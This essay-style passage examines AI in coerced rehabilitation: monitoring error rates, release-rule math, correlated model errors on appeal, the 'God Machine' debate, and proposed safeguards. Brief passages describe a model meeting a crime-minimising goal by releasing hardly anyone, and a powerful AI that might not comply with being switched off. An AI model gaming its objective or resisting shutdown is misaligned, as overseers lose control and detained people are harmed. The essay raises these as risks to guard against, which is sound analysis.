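Ligthart and colleagues point out that a court can force someone to use a tool that isn't itself coercive. An offender can ignore an app that shows how much money he has saved by not drinking, but he may go back to prison if he takes off his court-ordered bracelet. To judge whether such tools interfere with a person's mind, the researchers would ask whether the tools appeal to reason, whether the person can resist them, and whether they work through his thoughts rather than directly on his brain. They concede that it may be hard to draw a convincing line between these tools and an ordinary prison sentence or therapy course.

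When testing is frequent, even a small error rate matters. A reading every thirty minutes adds up to 17,520 a year. If one in 10,000 were falsely positive, Daniel would have nearly two false alarms a year without drinking. He might lose only an hour if his officer responds by asking for a breath test the same day, but he could lose his job if she has him arrested before checking the result.

*Morrissey v. Brewer* guarantees Daniel a hearing before the state sends him back to prison, and he can contest a false reading there. The Tennessee schoolgirl had no hearing before her night in jail. But an officer may be able to impose an earlier curfew or more frequent tests on Daniel without a hearing, and these measures can make another violation more likely.

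*Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (Government Office for Science, 2026) summarises an October 2024 meeting of experts for British policymakers. The experts thought the evidence was mixed on whether electronic monitoring, such as ankle tags, and risk assessment tools change behaviour. They were more positive about apps and chatbots that help people deal with addiction or take responsibility for themselves, and saw good evidence that these tools add value when they support the relationship between an offender and probation staff rather than replace it. They cited Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands, which make limited use of technology, mainly to help trained professionals.

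The note records the views of one group of experts, who met before Britain announced its pilot of phone check-ins in 2025, but their main advice would still apply to the pilot. They thought that a government should decide what it wants to achieve before asking whether technology can help, and that results depend more on how services use a device than on what it can do.

If an app saves Daniel's officer ten hours a week, the probation service could let her spend twelve more minutes a week with each of the fifty people she supervises. It could instead give her more people to supervise, and Daniel might then see her less often than he did before he had the app.

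## Which lessons carry over to more capable AI

When Daniel's ankle bracelet detects alcohol, his parole officer still decides what happens next. More capable AI could do her job, the counsellor's and the parole board's. Suppose a court sends Daniel to a locked treatment centre where one AI model does all three jobs. It talks to him about his drinking every evening, reads his sensors all day and decides when he goes home.

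No outcome studies exist of more capable AI systems correcting human behaviour. The history of coerced rehabilitation is still useful because it is often clear why the old institutions failed, and we can ask whether the same causes would be present with these systems.

### Discretion without a career

Elmira's instructors could delay a man's release after a quarrel, and parole boards could free people early because the prisons were full. A model has no personal quarrels, career or budget to influence its decisions. It can apply the same standard to the last case of the day as to the first. Its operator can also keep a complete log of its inputs and decisions, whereas a man's lawyer at Patuxent often had one report and one witness to work with.

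Some evidence suggests that models are more consistent than judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the appeal of a defendant convicted of aiding war crimes, which 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experimenters varied whether a previous ruling favoured upholding the conviction and whether the defendant deserved sympathy. In one version he deeply regretted the war's violence and joined a reconciliation commission, and in the other he publicly ridiculed the tribunal. When the previous ruling favoured upholding the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, the model upheld it in all 25 runs, but only about 40% of the judges did. The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

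Only about eight judges decided each version of the case, and 25 runs of one model aren't 25 independent decision-makers. But Posner and Saran got largely the same results from many other models. Law students also behaved like the model, so it is unclear whether ignoring sympathy is a sign of a better judge or an inexperienced one. Consistency would protect Daniel from a board member who dislikes his manner, but it would also remove the mercy Lewis admired in juries who refused to convict when the penalty shocked them.

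Human officials also miss some violations and choose to overlook others. Suppose that Daniel, on parole, breaks minor conditions twenty times a year, such as by coming home ten minutes late. If his officer notices four of these violations and overlooks two of them, Daniel receives two penalties a year. A model that monitors him constantly and overlooks nothing would impose twenty under the same rules. Whoever wrote the rules probably assumed that officers would miss most violations, so a state that automates enforcement has to make the rules milder to keep the burden the same.

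The model has no career to protect, but that won't help Daniel if its operator's interests determine its settings. If a company earns $50 a day for each resident, a stricter setting that keeps him for another thirty weeks brings in $10,500. A government agency has the same motive that led Patuxent's staff to overpredict danger, because the news covers its wrongful releases but not its wrongful detentions. If the agency trains a model to minimise crimes by released residents, the model can do so by releasing hardly anyone.

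In coerced rehabilitation, hundreds of officials had motives to delay release, but some were more willing than others to grant it. If a single AI model makes these decisions, one manager can make release harder for everyone overnight by changing its settings. The change does at least leave a record, whereas a parole board can become more cautious without anyone writing it down. It is unknown whether operators would let outsiders see that record, or whether a much more capable model would pursue only the aims its operator gave it.

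### Waiting for 26 clean weeks

Software could keep a penalty in proportion more precisely than a prison can. It could respond to a missed session with one evening's curfew, add up every restriction it had imposed and stop at a limit. But Patuxent was expensive to run, which gave Maryland a financial reason to send people home. Software could remove that reason, because watching someone for another year might cost almost nothing once the sensors and software exist. It is also unclear how to weigh surveillance against other penalties. People have some idea how a week in a cell compares with a fine, but not how it compares with a year in which a machine listens to everything they say.

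A release rule can also be disproportionate without anyone intending it. Suppose the treatment centre will release Daniel after 26 clean weeks in a row. He complies fully, but the system wrongly flags him in 5% of weeks, and each flag resets his count to zero.

Let *p* be the chance of a clean week, here 0.95, and *E*(*n*) the average wait for *n* clean weeks in a row. Daniel first needs *n* − 1 clean weeks in a row, and then one more week passes. With probability *p* he is finished, and otherwise he starts again. So *E*(*n*) = *E*(*n* − 1) + 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*(*n*), which gives *E*(*n*) = (1 − *p*^*n*) / ((1 − *p*)*p*^*n*). With *n* = 26, the average wait is (1 − 0.95^26) / (0.05 × 0.95^26), or about 56 weeks.

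| Weeks with a false flag | Chance of release at week 26 | Average wait | Still held after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77% | 30 weeks | 3% |
| 5% | 26% | 56 weeks | 39% |
| 10% | 6% | 145 weeks | 77% |
| Any rate, with a fixed 26-week cap | 100% | 26 weeks | 0% |

A system that judges a compliant person correctly in 95% of weeks more than doubles his stay. Later errors add more time. A false flag in the first week adds one week to Daniel's stay, while one in the 26th week adds six months.

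Constant observation makes it easy to wrongly flag about 5% of weeks. Daniel's bracelet takes 336 readings a week, so one false reading in 6,500 is enough. The rate may also vary widely between people. If a medicine or an accent causes the errors, half the residents might never get a false flag while the other half get one in 10% of weeks. The average rate would still be 5%, but the first half would leave after 26 weeks and the second half after an average of 145.

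The rule separates compliant people from those who drink. Someone who drinks one week in ten would wait about 400 weeks on average if the system always caught them. But that is nearly eight years for drinking about five times a year, and no court would openly impose it for a $400 burglary.

The centre could instead release anyone with no more than three flags in 26 weeks. That would free 96% of fully compliant residents on time, along with nearly half of those who drink in one week out of ten. A fixed cap on the length of stay frees everyone, including people who drink every day. Whether that is acceptable depends on their offence. It probably is for a burglar who stole $400, because the court can punish him again if he commits another crime.

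### When the judge is also the therapist

Due process requires that Daniel be told what he must do and what counts against him. A model could do this better than a board that tells him to come back next year, since it could explain the evidence at any hour and in words he understands. But an update may change how the model applies a rule, so that a joke it ignored on Monday counts as hostility on Tuesday. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that American government agencies should have to follow a new procedure whenever updating a model effectively amends the rule it applies, and should keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests and versions.

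Daniel is also owed reasons for the decision. The war crimes experiment showed that the reasons judges give can leave out what mattered. With a model, Daniel's lawyer could run his case a hundred times with the canteen fight in the file and a hundred times without it. If the model releases him in 20 of the first set and 90 of the second, the fight was decisive, even if the written reasons don't mention it. Nobody can do this with a parole board. However, the lawyer would need access to the exact version that decided the case, and the written reasons could still mislead people who never run the test. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), a paper on AI in benefit claims, warns that language models give fluent, assured answers whether or not the evidence justifies them. When an IPP prisoner's file was empty, the panel might at least notice, whereas a model could write a confident paragraph about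 his risk anyway.

The same model would probably repeat its mistake on appeal, so the state might offer an appeal to a different one. That helps less if the two models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, among models acting as judges, correlation was about as high between providers as within one, so a second opinion from another company may not be independent. The state would also struggle to check this. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, measuring shared error usually requires knowing the right answers, which operators don't have when a system is in use.

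In the clean weeks example, suppose a second model, also wrong about 5% of compliant weeks, rechecks every flag and can cancel it. If its errors are independent of the first model's, both are wrong in 0.25% of weeks, and Daniel's average wait falls from 56 weeks to 27. If it repeats half of the first model's mistakes, he waits 37 weeks, and if it repeats them all, the appeal doesn't shorten his wait.

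*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard, and argues that people should also be able to challenge the prompt and the choice of model. A judge who reads only the model's summary will usually agree with it, as judges usually agreed with psychiatrists. But AI could also help the judge and Daniel's lawyer. Caputo argues that AI could make large official records much cheaper to examine, and a lawyer might search a year of logs in an afternoon.

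The complete logs that help Daniel's lawyer challenge a decision also give Daniel a reason to tell his therapist nothing. If he tells the model that he dreamed about whisky, the same model may use this a minute later to decide when he goes home. Fifty men at Patuxent refused examination over a similar threat. A human therapist can forget a remark or leave it out of the notes, but the logs keep everything Daniel says.

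### A machine that blocks only the worst acts

Treatment centres and parole boards restrict people for months or years because nobody knows when a crime will happen. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2016) describe an imaginary computer, the "God Machine", that would remove this uncertainty by monitoring everyone's thoughts. It would intervene only against grave wrongs such as murder, torture and rape. When someone was about to decide to commit such an act, or had just decided to, the machine would change their mind or make them forget the idea, without their noticing. It would ignore petty theft, so it probably wouldn't stop Daniel from robbing the shop's till. Persson and Savulescu don't expect anyone to build the machine, but use it to ask what exactly would be wrong with it.

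The case for the God Machine is stronger than the case for Patuxent. Maryland had to choose between locking Breeding up, perhaps for life, and leaving him free to strangle a woman. The God Machine would have let him go home and stopped him from killing her. Nobody would spend extra years in prison because of a prediction or have to show insight to a board. The law already forbids murder, so the machine takes away no freedom that anyone had a right to use. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes Savulescu and Persson's view that any loss of freedom would be outweighed because "there are no victims suffering from serious crimes".

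The argument for AI that corrects human behaviour becomes stronger as weapons become more destructive. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu argued that people can now wipe out life on Earth and that moral education is probably too weak to prevent it. If one person could kill millions, anyone who rejects such AI has to explain why the killer's freedom to make that choice matters more than the victims' lives.

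Persson and Savulescu also deny that the machine would make a decent person less free. They argue that someone who happily stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked stays there freely, and that a person who never plans a murder is in the same position. Harris (2016) replies in *Moral Blindness* that someone whose passport has secretly stopped being valid has lost something, even if he never travels. Harris is right that an unused freedom can matter, but the freedom to travel is worth far more than the freedom to murder. Pugh (2017) similarly argues in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that those who say people need the "freedom to fall" still have to explain why this freedom is worth more than people behaving morally.

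A better objection is that nobody could catch the machine's mistakes. It does well on proportionality, because it acts briefly and only against the worst crimes, but it provides no due process. Suppose a woman is about to shoot a man who is trying to kill her, and the machine mistakes this for murder. She forgets to defend herself and nobody finds out why, whereas Daniel can at least see that his count has gone back to zero.

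Harris had asked how anyone would review the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could decide borderline cases. Some acts would stay forbidden or permitted forever, and if members were about to change this, the machine would alter their decision. They defend this limit on democracy by pointing out that voters helped Hitler to power. The limit would restrain a murderous majority, but it would also make permanent the errors of whoever chose those acts. England hanged men for having sex with each other as late as 1835. A God Machine built by that generation might have blocked both sex between men and any vote to legalise it.

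Harris also fears that a machine able to think for itself could convince itself to interfere more widely, for example by making all future children blind to spare them temptation. The example is far-fetched, but institutions do extend their reach in this way. Maryland's plan to confine dangerous people indefinitely began with a murderer, but Patuxent, the institution built for it, soon held thieves.

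### A kind master

Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, objects to the God Machine even if it only stops people from doing wrong. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave still isn't free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The techniques the God Machine uses to change intentions to do wrong could change any other intention too, so Sparrow concludes that it removes people's freedom altogether.

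As it stands, this argument wrongly implies that citizens of a well-run democracy are slaves, because the police could break into almost anyone's house. Pettit's own answer is that power doesn't dominate people who can effectively contest how others use it. Citizens can sue the police or vote for a government that restrains them. The subjects of the God Machine can do neither, because they don't know when it has acted and their representatives can't change its fixed lists. Sparrow's argument therefore makes due process part of freedom, so a corrective system without due process can't make up for its absence by being kind or accurate.

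Sparrow concedes that the harm the machine prevents might in theory justify it. But he expects that in practice governments would find it easier to make people docile than good. A society with institutions strong enough to control such a technology might not need it.

Price and Vold, two Cambridge philosophers, think a similar problem could arise without mind-reading. People often ignore the suffering of strangers, so very powerful machines would have to behave better than we do to be safe. Such machines might discourage lapses that we take for granted, such as favouring our own group. Price and Vold point out that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as when societies banned slavery and child labour in factories. But they also ask whether anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo" whose fences are too subtle to notice. The bans differ from those fences because people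 argued for them in public, knew when they came into force and could campaign to change them.

### Who chooses the goal

Letting people choose the help they get is another way to avoid domination. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. It contrasts "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help him live up to his own goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which others set the goals for him. Daniel receives guidance if he sets his phone to block payments to bars after nine o'clock, but imposition if a court chooses sobriety for him and orders him to use the same software. Sparrow also accepts blocks that Daniel sets for himself, within limits, because only Daniel's earlier self is ruling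 his later one.

Laukkonen and colleagues believe that any central attempt to define the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism. They would let many communities adapt AI to their own values and let people leave arrangements they dislike. This is a good answer for ordinary users, but a man under a court order can't leave. They also ask when a system may resist someone's stated wishes for the sake of his long-term flourishing. Almost every historical case of coerced rehabilitation raises this question, but they leave it for future research.

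In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly over whether people should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, once AI is better than any human at preventing disasters or stopping people from harming themselves, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this refusal to insisting on driving after self-driving cars have become safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that society shouldn't accept a "handover".

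Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. His stated position is close to that of OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating phrases about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published.

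The comparison with cars is weak when the AI's job is to correct people. A passenger chooses the destination, and everyone agrees that a crash is a failure, so accident statistics can show who drives better. People don't agree on when Daniel has reformed, or how many months of his life it is worth taking to prevent a burglary. Even if a model predicted burglaries better than every parole board, its predictions would not settle those questions. Amodei's distinction is useful but hard to apply here, because the company that sells the software may see deciding when Daniel goes home as a task, while Daniel sees it as government.

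### Five safeguards

The older institutions suggest how safeguards might work in a corrective AI system. One safeguard, based on limiting retributivism, is to cap the total burden on a person according to what they did. The cap would have to cover curfews, extra tests and the monitoring itself, because many mild penalties can add up to a severe one. How well it protected people would depend on the legislature that set it. In California, for example, fixed prison terms grew longer.

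Separating the helper from the enforcer would address Daniel's silence in therapy, because nothing he told the counselling system could reach the system that decided on his release. The two systems would need separate operators and records, since two copies of a model that share a memory would both have access to what he said. Most people would want an exception for an imminent threat to someone else's life, but such exceptions tend to grow, as OpenAI's did after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Another drawback is that the counselling system will sometimes learn of a relapse that an officer could have acted on, though Daniel might never have mentioned it without the separation.

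Outside review did more for Patuxent's inmates than any internal procedure, because courts could free men against the staff's advice. A reviewer of an AI system would likewise need the power to release people, as well as evidence from outside the system. Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that audit their AI against set standards. Audits can find a high error rate, but they can't show that Daniel's case is one of the errors, so he also needs an individual appeal. The state should also test the reviewers, which it could do by mixing fifty files with known mistakes into their ordinary work, without keeping anyone confined because of the test. If the reviewers caught only five, the state would know that human review was a formality.

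A right to refuse treatment means little if refusal delays release. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) warns that AI can preserve the appearance of choice while weakening people's ability to choose, and that bad guidance does the most harm to people with the least money or support. Daniel should therefore be able to ask for a human counsellor as well as decline the software. The right couldn't cover everything, so a man who has threatened to kill his former girlfriend could refuse therapy but shouldn't be able to refuse an ankle tag during his sentence. Rappeport's objection that those who most need help will turn it down is still unresolved.

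An end date is probably the most valuable safeguard, because it works even if nobody notices the system's mistakes. After 26 weeks, Daniel leaves unless the state proves something new against him at a hearing. That puts the burden of proof on the state, which has the logs. Parliament made a similar change for people on IPP licences, with immediate results. An end date will sometimes free a person who goes on to kill. A legislature that can't accept this for the most serious crimes could set a later date for those crimes, but should do so before the sentence begins.

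The law that authorises the system should expire too, perhaps after five years, so that legislators have to look at the results before renewing it. An expiry date works only while people can still switch the system off. If an AI system became too powerful for that, it would stop on that date only if it complied, and everyone under it would depend on its goodwill, like a slave with a kind master.
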